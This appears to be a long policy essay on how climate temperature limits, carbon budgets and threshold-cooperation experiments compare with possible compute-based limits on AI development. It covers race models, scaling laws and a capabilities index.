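The speed-limit defence works only for people who know that the limit is a chosen number. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021) describes how people misread the IPCC's best-known picture of climate risk, the "burning embers" diagram, whose bars shade from white through yellow and red to purple as temperature rises. The scientists who drew it blurred the colours to show that risk rises gradually, but some readers still saw sharp lines. People who mistake a chosen limit for a physical threshold will wrongly feel safe just below it and doomed just above it.

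Scientists' judgements about how much warming brings serious risk have also changed a lot. In 2001 the IPCC rated the risk of events such as the collapse of the great ice sheets as "high" from about 5.5°C of warming. By 2018 it had lowered that threshold to below 2°C. A government that had based its limit on the 2001 figure would have had to abandon it. So anyone who sets a limit on something poorly understood should say which risks they had in mind, and expect to revise the limit.

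They should also say how sure they want to be of keeping to it. *The risk of climate ruin*, a paper on how to define intolerable climate risk, points out that climate negotiators never did. A 50% chance and an 83% chance of staying within 1.5°C give very different carbon budgets, and the Paris Agreement offers no way to choose between them.

### What to steer by

In October 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel published a commentary in *Nature*, "Ditch the 2 °C warming goal". They thought global surface temperature was a poor basis for a climate goal. It had hardly risen for sixteen years, even though the planet had kept gaining heat, mostly in the oceans. More importantly, no government controls it. Kennel said in the university's announcement, *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'* (2014), that diplomats who negotiate over a temperature don't know what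 they are signing up to.

Victor and Kennel wanted a set of "vital signs" instead. Their candidates included the heat stored in the oceans, temperatures near the poles, the concentration of greenhouse gases and an index of extreme weather. In The New York Times piece, Victor argued that central bankers don't set interest rates by a single indicator, and he couldn't think of any complex area of regulation that works that way. He also cited the UN's development goals for poverty, health and education as evidence that people respond to goals when the indicators move within a few years after they act.

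Rahmstorf replied within hours that natural swings push the yearly temperature only about 0.1°C from its long-term trend, which hardly matters when the limit is 2°C. He argued that an index of extreme weather would vary far more, because extreme events are rare by definition, and that ocean heat has little to do with conditions on land. Knutti and colleagues add that the deep ocean lags the surface by hundreds of years and that measurements from before the 2000s are poor. Rahmstorf didn't object to extra limits on things like ocean acidity, provided they didn't replace the temperature limit.

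A limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases is a more serious alternative to a temperature limit, because concentration is closer to what people emit. Rahmstorf argues against it because scientists are uncertain how strongly the climate responds. At the time, the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. If governments had agreed on a concentration, they might have had to renegotiate it each time that estimate changed. With a temperature limit, they can keep the same goal while scientists adjust the emissions that go with it.

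Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, described the trade-off in a comment that Victor quotes with approval. Scientists can give only probabilities for the temperature that emissions will produce and the damage that concentrations will cause. If the target is close to the harm, people are unsure what they must do to meet it, and if it is close to what they control, they are unsure how much harm meeting it will prevent.

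Rahmstorf and Knutti make the stronger case on the choice of a physical measure. The carbon budget also addresses much of Victor's complaint, because it converts degrees into tonnes of emissions, which governments can control. But this works only because warming rises almost linearly with emissions. Without such a conversion, everybody could agree on a target stated in terms of harm and not know how to act on it. Regulators would have to limit something they could control and keep checking that it was still related to the danger.

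### Borrowing against later removal

*Overshoot* means passing a temperature limit for a time and later returning below it, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. It is like a household borrowing to spend beyond its budget, because on paper every tonne that somebody promises to remove in 2070 allows somebody else to emit a tonne today.

The models that governments consult about climate policy rely heavily on this kind of borrowing. Victor, a lead author of the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions, wrote that essentially all its scenarios with a decent chance of staying within 2°C relied "massively" on one technology, which involves growing plants to absorb carbon dioxide, burning them to make electricity, and burying the resulting carbon dioxide underground. By his count, no power plants of this kind were operating anywhere at the time.

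This affected the cost figures too. Rahmstorf had cited an IPCC estimate that keeping to 2°C would slow the growth of consumption by only 0.06 percentage points a year. Victor replied that the number came from just 14 model runs, in which all countries cooperated almost at once and every technology worked as hoped. More realistic assumptions raised the cost by up to a factor of three, and many models no longer produced any pathway that met the limit. Peters (2016), in *Informing policy in accordance with best available science*, had a similar worry about the special report on 1.5°C and urged that it avoid "a fixation on developing unachievable mitigation pathways".

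*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains why politicians find it attractive to allow overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C and later returns to it. The carbon budget can then be said to run out either when warming first passes 1.5°C or when it comes back down to 1.5°C decades later. The second definition permits far more emissions in the meantime, and no government in office has to admit to having failed. Oliver Geden, a German political scientist and co-author of the paper, has written about this for years.

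At the central estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, bringing the temperature back down from 1.8 to 1.5°C would mean removing about 670 billion tonnes, on top of offsetting any continuing emissions. That is nearly sixteen years of emissions at the 2025 rate. Cutting methane could provide some of the cooling. Still, *Global warming* (Throp and Laybourn, 2023) reasonably calls it "a huge gamble" to keep burning fossil fuels in the expectation that somebody will remove the carbon dioxide later.

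Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* describes a remedy that Rogelj and colleagues have proposed. Most strategies aim at a temperature in the year 2100, which allows decades of borrowing. The Paris limits apply at all times, so the researchers want governments to plan around the next few decades instead. This seems right, if incomplete, and has no downside. It also leaves a place for carbon removal, which is now the only way back to 1.5°C. Removal becomes a problem when people promise it in place of cuts they could make today.

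Overshoot also relies on later cooling to undo the damage, but cooling would undo only part of it. Heatwaves should become rarer again, but an extinct species won't come back, and Greenland's ice sheet, once lost, might regrow only in a climate colder than today's. A budget must not allow overshoot where the harm is permanent.

### Deadlines that pass

Dividing the carbon budget by yearly emissions shows when it would run out. The special report estimated that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate, and that staying within the limit would require cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers reported this as "12 years" to prevent a catastrophe. Asayama and colleagues trace how a vague promise to avoid danger became a temperature, then a budget and then a deadline. Two research institutes, in Canada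 and Germany, put clocks on their websites that counted down the seconds.

The critics fear that if 2030 passes without civilisation collapsing, some people will decide that the scientists raised a false alarm, and others that it is too late to act. Hulme, who also co-wrote the paper, told Grist that passing 1.5°C would breed cynicism, disillusion and a loss of focus. The group also worries that a countdown encourages drastic measures such as *solar geoengineering*, or reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could keep warming below the limit without cutting emissions.

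Several climate deadlines have passed. Before the Copenhagen summit in 2009, 56 newspapers said in a joint editorial that the next 14 days would determine the chances of controlling climate change. In 2017 seven prominent figures wrote in *Nature* that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable unless emissions began to fall by 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) returned to their essay and asked "Now what?" after the three years had passed.

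There is little evidence that missed deadlines cause fatalism. Allen says that people who send him abusive mail used to call climate change a hoax and now accuse him of hiding how doomed everyone is, and he had read that Hannah Ritchie of *Our World in Data* had noticed the same shift. But people who write angry letters to climate scientists are not a representative sample. Cointe and Guillemot, by contrast, observed that calls to "Keep 1.5 Alive" grew louder as the target slipped out of reach.

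Deadlines seem to prompt people to act at first. Asayama, who dislikes them, accepts that the "12 years" slogan may have produced what psychologists call a "focus dividend", the extra attention people give to whatever is running short. The slogan helped to inspire the Green New Deal, a plan for public spending on climate and social programmes in the United States, and it spread along with the school strikes. But according to the same psychologists, people also stop noticing whatever lies outside that focus, such as whether a policy is fair to poor countries.

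Allen responds to fatalism by saying that 1.5°C was always more like a New Year's resolution, since a smoker who fails to quit on 1 January still has every reason to quit on the 3rd. Rogelj argues in more legal terms that the commitments governments made in Paris do not lapse when warming passes 1.5°C, and that each further fraction of a degree does more harm. Both replies are sound, but they came late. If governments had said in 2015 what they would do if they missed the limit, missing it would have triggered a plan instead of an argument about whether all was lost. Any limit that might be broken needs such a plan from the start.

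A limit also needs someone to declare that it has been broken. The average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, but the Paris limit refers to human-caused warming averaged over 20 to 30 years, which had not reached 1.5°C, according to Climate Analytics' *Latest science on the 1.5°C limit of the Paris Agreement* (2025). Allen reports that many countries want the crossing of 1.5°C to trigger compensation payments for climate damage, and that others strongly disagree. If payments depend on the date of crossing, lawyers will have reason to dispute even a tenth of a degree in the nineteenth-century temperature record.

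### Too lax for reefs and ice sheets

While Hulme says that 1.5°C was 99% impossible from the start, other researchers think the limit is too high. Scientists who study *tipping points*, the levels beyond which a reef, forest or ice sheet goes into a decline that feeds itself, want the world to aim for about 1°C. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Push for More Ambitious Climate Targets* (2026) quotes Melanie McField, a reef specialist, who says that global temperature has rarely if ever varied by more than a degree either way in the 12,000 years since the last ice age. On this view, the Stockholm team was right to warn about 1°C in 1990.

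The special report supports them on reefs, since a limit at which up to 90% of the remaining coral dies isn't safe for coral. On ice, Climate Analytics, a research institute that defends the 1.5°C limit, accepts that the seas would eventually rise by several metres even if warming were held there. Small island states fought for the limit to survive, but over the centuries it may not be enough for some of them.

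Throp and Laybourn would drop the single temperature limit and have governments name the disasters they want to avoid, such as particular tipping points or simultaneous harvest failures in several major farming regions. This would make the policy's purpose clearer, but it has a serious weakness as a guide to action because the temperatures at which these disasters would happen are so uncertain. The IPCC's estimate of the warming at which Greenland begins to risk irreversible ice loss fell from 1.9°C to 1°C between one assessment and the next.

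The more basic problem with a 1°C limit is that the world has already passed it. Human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025. Getting back to 1°C by acting on carbon dioxide alone would require ending emissions and also removing some 820 billion tonnes, or about twenty years of emissions at the current rate. Knutti and colleagues argue that the exact limit doesn't matter for now, because governments would have to make much the same decisions today for 1.5°C as for 2°C. They want agreement on how to start cutting emissions, and think the final limit can be settled later.

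That is good practical advice, but it doesn't protect the reefs. A limit on a global average will always be too loose for those most exposed, so whoever sets it is deciding, openly or not, which losses to accept.

### The record since 2015

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the emission cuts that countries have promised with the cuts that the Paris limits require. Its report of October 2026 says that passing 1.5°C is now "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP: Opportunity has 'been lost' to meet 1.5C warming limit* (2026). In the best case that its authors consider, warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and falls back to 1.5°C by 2100. The promised cuts are nowhere near enough for that:

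| Change in greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest peak | −18% | −45% |
| Promised by countries | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |

In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even if every country kept its promise, the gap between the two rows would be roughly 18 to 20 billion tonnes a year by 2035, about a third of current emissions.

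1.5°C has therefore failed as a limit, but the outlook has improved since governments adopted it. In 2015 Knutti and colleagues wrote that the world could be heading for 3–5°C of warming by 2100. In 2023 Hood put the likely figure at about 2.8°C, and in 2024 Rogelj gave a range of 2.5–3°C under the policies then in force. Taken at face value, these estimates show the middle of the range falling by more than a degree, much more than the half-degree between the two Paris limits.

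The change in emissions is less dramatic. They grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8% a year after that. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would now be 8 or 9% higher, a difference of about 5 billion tonnes a year. The slowdown is significant, but emissions are still around their highest level ever.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the target, because nobody can observe the same ten years without one. Some of the improvement in the forecasts comes from correcting older projections, which often assumed that the world would burn far more coal than now seems likely. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also became much cheaper over the same period, helped by subsidies that several countries had introduced long before Paris. The Paris Agreement also had countries submit national plans and strengthen them every few years, which might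 have done some good with a limit of 2°C or with no number at all.

The target plausibly deserves some of the credit. After the special report, governments and companies began to adopt net-zero dates taken from the pathways to 1.5°C, and some of the resulting laws and investments would probably not have happened otherwise. But Hood notes that most corporate plans "aligned" with 1.5°C fail close inspection. Knutti and colleagues had found the 2°C target ineffective at bringing about the necessary cuts in the years before Paris, when clean energy cost more and countries had promised less. Most likely, the 1.5°C target gave direction to policies that falling costs had made affordable, and would have achieved little if costs had not fallen.

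The journalist David Roberts defended the 2°C target in 2014 on narrower grounds, as a way for people to measure their governments' failure. The 1.5°C limit has at least served that purpose. UNEP can calculate each year how far governments are falling short only because they agreed on a limit.

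## Whether a known threshold helps rivals cooperate

An agreed limit may help rivals cooperate, as well as show how far governments are falling short. Many countries would cut emissions faster, and some AI companies might slow down, if they trusted their rivals to do the same. To act together, they need a shared idea of how much to do, and a number provides one. On this argument, it hardly matters that 1.5°C is partly arbitrary, as long as each country expects the others to use it.

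The economist Thomas Schelling called such a shared expectation a *focal point* in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Many other places would work as well, but people expect others to think of the station. In another puzzle, two people separately wrote down how much of $100 they wanted, and both got nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 asked for $50.

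Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, argue that the 2°C limit is best understood as a point for countries to coordinate on, and that it is good enough for that purpose. They don't think it divides safety from catastrophe or strikes the best balance of costs and benefits. Nordhaus, who first suggested 2°C, later put that balance at about 3.5°C. If Jaeger and Jaeger are right, governments needn't panic when warming passes the limit for a while, and can move it after a few decades of experience.

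A focal point helps countries settle on a number, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep to it. A student who expects the stranger to be at Grand Central has no reason to go anywhere else, but a country that expects all the others to cut emissions can still save money by cutting less. Countries might have a reason to keep to the number if exceeding it would cause a catastrophe, and researchers have tested this in laboratory experiments with real money.

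### Paying to avoid a loss

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known early version of the game in 2008. Six students received €40 each and played ten rounds, paying €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each time. The group had to collect €120, half its money. If it fell short, the players risked losing whatever they had kept, and they knew the probability of that loss from the start.

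Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%. The failures at 10% made sense, since a player who paid nothing would keep €36 on average and one who paid a fair share would keep €20. At 90%, a player who paid nothing would keep only €4 on average, yet half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly. The players all knew the target but had no way to discuss it.

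Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let the players communicate and tested two kinds of uncertainty separately. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, put them in groups of ten, and didn't mention the climate. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, and could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the pool had fewer than 150 chips at the end, every member lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20 so that nobody would go home in debt.

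Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. In some groups, the players knew both the threshold and the loss. In others, they knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both, and a computerised wheel picked the unknown values at the end.

Eight of the ten groups that knew everything reached 150 chips, and in each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than promised. All ten groups that were unsure only of the loss succeeded. When the threshold was uncertain, the average pool held 77 chips, too few for even the lowest possible threshold. Adding uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80% chance of losing, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

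Players with an uncertain threshold proposed more than the others, an average of 166 chips against 152, but then gave about half that. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when it was known. This counts against the idea that any shared number is enough for rivals to cooperate. The players had focal points in each other's proposals and in 150, the obvious middle of the range, but didn't keep to them.

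### What one chip is worth

The collapse happens because of how much a single chip is worth to the player who buys it. Suppose the threshold is 150 and all ten players plan to give 15 chips. Each buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6 in total. A player who holds back one expensive chip gains 95 cents, which is the €1 saved minus the 5 cents the chip would have earned. But the pool then holds only 149 chips, so the player loses €15. Holding back all 15 chips gains €5.25 and also costs the player €15.

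A player who expects the others to give 15 chips therefore has no reason to give less. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, since one person's chips are wasted if nobody else contributes. The group only has to settle on the better equilibrium, and talking and an obvious target number both help.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and everyone plans to give 20 chips to be safe, a player who holds back one expensive chip still gains 95 cents. Doing so raises the chance of the loss by only one in a hundred, which costs the player 15 cents on average. The player comes out 80 cents ahead, and the same is true of the next expensive chip. But each of these chips costs €1 and gives the ten players €2 in total benefits, so the group loses when a player holds one back. Once everyone has held back the expensive chips, the pool is down to 100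 and the loss is certain. Then even the cheap chips aren't worth buying. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by giving less, but all of them end up worse off when everyone does so.

The uncertainty at which one game turns into the other depends on the stakes:

widest range that supports cooperation = loss ÷ (price of a chip − the buyer's own return from it)

In the Magdeburg game this is 15 ÷ (1.00 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five thresholds, each centred on 150, with 100 students per threshold. The second column below shows what an expensive chip is worth to its buyer when everyone else gives enough to be safe.

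| Threshold (chips) | Value to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, even the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30% chance of doing so. With a range of 140 to 160, every group lost. The change comes where the formula predicts, which is impressive for such a simple model. But the results in the top and bottom rows exactly match those of 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups, and the second probably isn't an independent repeat of the first.

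### Repeated games and Colombian fishers

Later experiments found a weaker effect when people played for longer. In *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), Dannenberg and four other economists used Milinski's game of six players and ten rounds, adding proposals and pledges. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell repeated it with 240 people at an Australian university. Each player had $40, and groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of what they had left.

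In Hurlstone's experiment, nine of ten groups reached the threshold when they knew it was $120. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, groups contributed $101 on average, which gave them a 42% chance of avoiding the loss. The corresponding figures in the 2015 experiment were almost the same, at 100% and 42%.

Most of the drop happened because uncertainty made safety too expensive, not because cooperation collapsed again. Being certain of reaching a $240 threshold would have taken every dollar the group had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the group's best plan was to pay in about $107, for a 44% chance of avoiding the loss. The players came close to that, whereas purely selfish players would have paid about $11. Uncertainty did also weaken cooperation, since contributions fell over the ten rounds.

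Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through, as scientists might if they detected an approaching tipping point. Narrowing the threshold's range to $84–156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised average contributions to $124 and the chance of avoiding the loss to 61%, although with only ten groups the improvement in the odds could be luck. Only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, which would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120. The rest mostly aimed for the middle of the range, which shows that people can coordinate on a target that is too low to guarantee safety.

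An uncertain threshold still seems better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

The field evidence comes from people who live off a shared resource. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran a fishing game with 256 fishers in four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared a stock of 50 imaginary fish, could talk freely, and earned 500 pesos for each fish they caught. From the seventh round, some groups faced a climate event that would slow the stock's recovery whenever the stock fell below 28 fish. Some of these groups knew that the event had happened, others knew that it had a 50% chance each round, and the rest knew only that the chance was between 10% and 90%.

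All three groups caught less than fishers who faced no such event, and cooperation didn't break down. Rocha and colleagues conclude that telling people about uncertainty is more useful for policy than locating tipping points exactly. Their game can't show that locating them is less useful, because every fisher knew the threshold was 28 fish and was unsure only whether it would come into force. The result fits the Magdeburg finding that people cooperate well when they know where the threshold is but not how bad crossing it will be.

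### From poker chips to AI

Nobody knows where the threshold is for AI. In the Magdeburg game, the widest range for the threshold was 100 to 200 chips, a factor of two. An estimate of the dangerous amount of training compute that was right to within a factor of 30 either way would span a factor of 900, and the actual uncertainty is larger. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks countries will keep doing too little unless uncertainty about the threshold falls to near zero, which he thinks can't happen even for the climate.

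The formula allows for more uncertainty than that, because a bigger loss supports cooperation over a wider range. A factor of 900 is nearly ten doublings. If each doubling is equally likely to cross the threshold, a company that doubles its largest training run takes about a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Anyone who believed that and expected to die in the catastrophe would have a very strong reason not to go ahead. So uncertainty over several orders of magnitude doesn't by itself rule out cooperation.

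But the rules told the students in Magdeburg that the threshold existed. An executive who thinks there is only a 1% chance that AI has such a threshold would put the risk of the same doubling at one in a thousand, and might accept it. A rival who thinks the chance is 50% would put the risk at one in twenty. The two would see different incentives, and agreeing on a number wouldn't change how likely either thinks it is that the threshold exists.

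They also don't know the odds, whereas the spinning wheel's odds were known. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some experiments find that groups do worse when they don't know how likely each possible threshold is, while others find no significant difference.

The climate games also had no prize for coming first. A player who held back chips saved a little money but gained no lasting advantage, whereas an AI company that pulls ahead may win customers, investors and influence. If the Magdeburg experiment had included a €10 prize for whoever gave the fewest chips, a player who gave nothing while everyone else gave 15 would have gained €15.25 and lost €15. Cooperation would then no longer have been an equilibrium, even with the threshold known to be exactly 150.

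That calculation assumes that the winner keeps the prize after the catastrophe. A company might well keep its lead after an accident that mostly hurt other people, but not after one that killed everybody. If the catastrophe would wipe out the prize, a known threshold should still work, in that rivals would race up to it and stop. With an uncertain threshold, every step forward brings more of the prize and a little more risk. In the formula, the prize adds to what a rival gives up by holding back, which narrows the range that supports cooperation.

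The game also lets a generous player make up for a stingy one, because their chips are added together. But if the danger from AI lies in the single most powerful model, nine careful companies can't make up for a tenth that crosses the line. Each company would know that its own choice could be decisive, which should encourage restraint, though the agreement would have no margin for error.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

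*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition for AI directly and finds that information can do harm. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a ceiling, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus caution wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution.

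A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it would as soon have a disaster as see the rival succeed. The ceiling on ability determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Ceiling on ability | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
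|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands has some reason to be careful, because it may be giving up safety in a race it would have won anyway. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader takes only as much caution as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 takes a caution level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it has no lead, it takes no precautions.

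The last row shows an exception. When the teams are on fairly good terms and cutting corners gives a large advantage, it is safer for everyone to know everyone's ability than for each team to know only its own, though knowing nothing is still safest. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case where teams know nothing, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. It has since moved a long way towards the case where everyone knows everyone's ability, because anyone can now compare the companies' released models on public tests.

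These results concern knowledge of who is ahead, while the threshold games concern knowledge of where the danger begins, so the two don't contradict each other. But rivals who share a limit want to know that the others are keeping to it, and figures that show this may also show who is ahead. The measures of AI progress that Anthropic and OpenAI favour could have that effect. An inspector could avoid this by confirming that each company is below an agreed level without revealing by how much.

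The race model is also theoretical, with no experiment to support it. It assumes that only one team can win and that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. It leaves out agreements between teams, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest them as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. They also suggest mergers and shared projects to reduce enmity.

### Students, states and companies

The threshold games are better evidence about individuals than about governments or companies. The players were anonymous, played for a few euros or dollars, and bore the whole loss themselves. A minister or chief executive answers to voters or shareholders, and may have left office before any harm arrives. Most of the studies had only ten groups for each set of rules, enough to detect a collapse in cooperation but not a modest improvement.

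The players in most versions were also equals, unlike the countries and companies that would have to agree on AI. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which the software made three of the six players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Once the players could choose freely, the three who had kept their money still paid much less than the others. Allowing pledges greatly improved the groups' chances, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them.

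In some ways, real negotiators face a harder task than the students did. The laboratory computer accurately showed everyone's contributions, whereas a government would have to find out whether a rival had secretly trained a larger model. Governments have also behaved much like the players who didn't know the threshold, agreeing on the Paris limits and then pledging too little to meet them.

But states have tools that the students lacked, and Barrett and Dannenberg mainly advise using them. If the threat of environmental damage is too uncertain to deter anyone, a treaty can add a penalty of its own. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that haven't joined. Those countries would lose more from the restrictions than they would gain by staying out, so joining is in their interest whether or not anyone knows exactly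 how much damage the ozone layer can take.

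## Whether compute predicts AI risk as carbon predicts warming

The experimenters designed the Magdeburg game so that every poker chip brought the group one step closer to the threshold. Each tonne of carbon dioxide likewise adds nearly the same amount of warming, because several physical effects happen to roughly cancel out. Whether compute adds to AI risk in the same way is an empirical question.

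Compute leads to harm only through several steps. Developers use it to make a model more capable, and some capabilities make the model dangerous. The danger turns into harm if somebody misuses the model or it acts in ways its developers didn't intend, and nothing stops the damage. The climate has a similar chain, from emissions to warming to damage, but the carbon budget covers only the first step, because governments had already chosen a temperature limit. An AI budget could likewise stop at capability if governments were willing to set a limit on it. That would help, because researchers have measured the step from compute to capability far better than the two that follow it.

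### Which total would run out

A budget makes sense only if the harm depends on a running total. The danger from AI could depend on all the compute anyone has ever used, on the largest single training run, or on the compute in use at a given moment.

All past compute would be the closest match to carbon dioxide, but much of it adds little to today's risk. OpenAI's 2018 training run for GPT-1, for example, adds nothing. Some products of compute do last. AI companies spend heavily on experiments to find which training recipes work, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and they keep what they learn. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. If this stock of knowledge and published models is the main source of danger, the right limit is a budget that never refills.

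Danger might instead arise when a model gains a skill that no earlier model had. The largest training run would then matter most, which favours a cap on the compute used in each run.

A third view is that danger comes from the number of AI copies running at once. The chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies of it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate of "millions" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A million copies looking for flaws in software could do much more damage than one. On this view, compute resembles methane, for which the rate of emissions matters more than the cumulative total, and the right limit is on how many chips run at once. Such a limit would have to cover much more than the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15%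 of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Past data can't show which of these views is right, because all three quantities have shot up together. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the latest one makes up 80% of the sum of all the record runs so far:

1 ÷ (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 0.8

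The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, chips from the past year make up about 60% of all the capacity ever sold, while a year of carbon dioxide emissions is less than 2% of the historical total. Climate scientists could also run models in which emissions peaked early or late and compare the warming, but nobody has a model of AI danger good enough for a similar comparison.

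In the absence of data, the largest training run seems the best guide to new kinds of danger, and the amount of compute in operation seems the best guide to how much damage a known kind could do. The case for counting all past compute is the weakest of the three, because so much of it went into models that are now obsolete. But total past compute is the only one of these measures that would justify a carbon-style budget.

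### Scaling laws

A budget also needs a stable and roughly proportional link between the total and the harm. Researchers describe the link between compute and performance with *scaling laws*, formulas that they fit to training runs of different sizes. The usual measure of performance is *loss*, which records how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest follows a simple rule:

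reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate that under the best-known version of the law, where α is about 0.15, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 8% of its answers wrong. Training it with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would cut the error rate to 4%, and reaching 2% would take about 8 × 10^27. The second halving takes about 90 times as much extra compute as the first. If the developer added only another 9 × 10^25 FLOP after the first halving, the error rate would fall from 4% to about 3.6%.

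Capability therefore tends to follow the logarithm of compute. Each doubling has a similar effect, so the same amount of added compute matters much less when the total is already large. Warming would follow the same pattern as carbon dioxide emissions accumulate, but the ocean and land sinks weaken, which makes the relationship roughly linear. Nobody has found a comparable effect for compute.

### Compute and the capabilities index

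Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, and ordinary tests cover too narrow a range to track progress over several years, because early models score zero on a hard mathematics test and recent ones get nearly everything right on an easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this by combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

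The method gives each model a capability, and each test a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known results, which in the original paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because the tests overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same one. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

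The calculation uses no information about compute, so it gives a fair test of whether compute predicts capability. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which shares a training recipe, and fitted this line:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

The slope k averaged 0.168, or about 9 points on the published index for every tenfold increase in compute, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families. This range is proportionally narrower than the IPCC's for the TCRE, but it comes from only twelve models, all made by one company.

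Individual models fit this pattern less closely. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Llama 2 scores 98 with 7 billion weights and 114 with 70 billion. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about ten times the compute, and it gained 15 points instead of the expected 9. The version with 34 billion weights scored slightly lower than the one with 13 billion. Errors of 7 or 8 points either way are normal for these older models, so a regulator couldn't rely on compute to rank any particular pair.

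Training compute also explains only part of the progress since then. GPT-4 scored 126 in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Astra used nearly fifty times as much training compute. At 9 to 15 points for each tenfold increase, the extra compute accounts for 15 to 25 of the 40 points. The rest must have come from better methods and data, and from using more compute to produce each answer.

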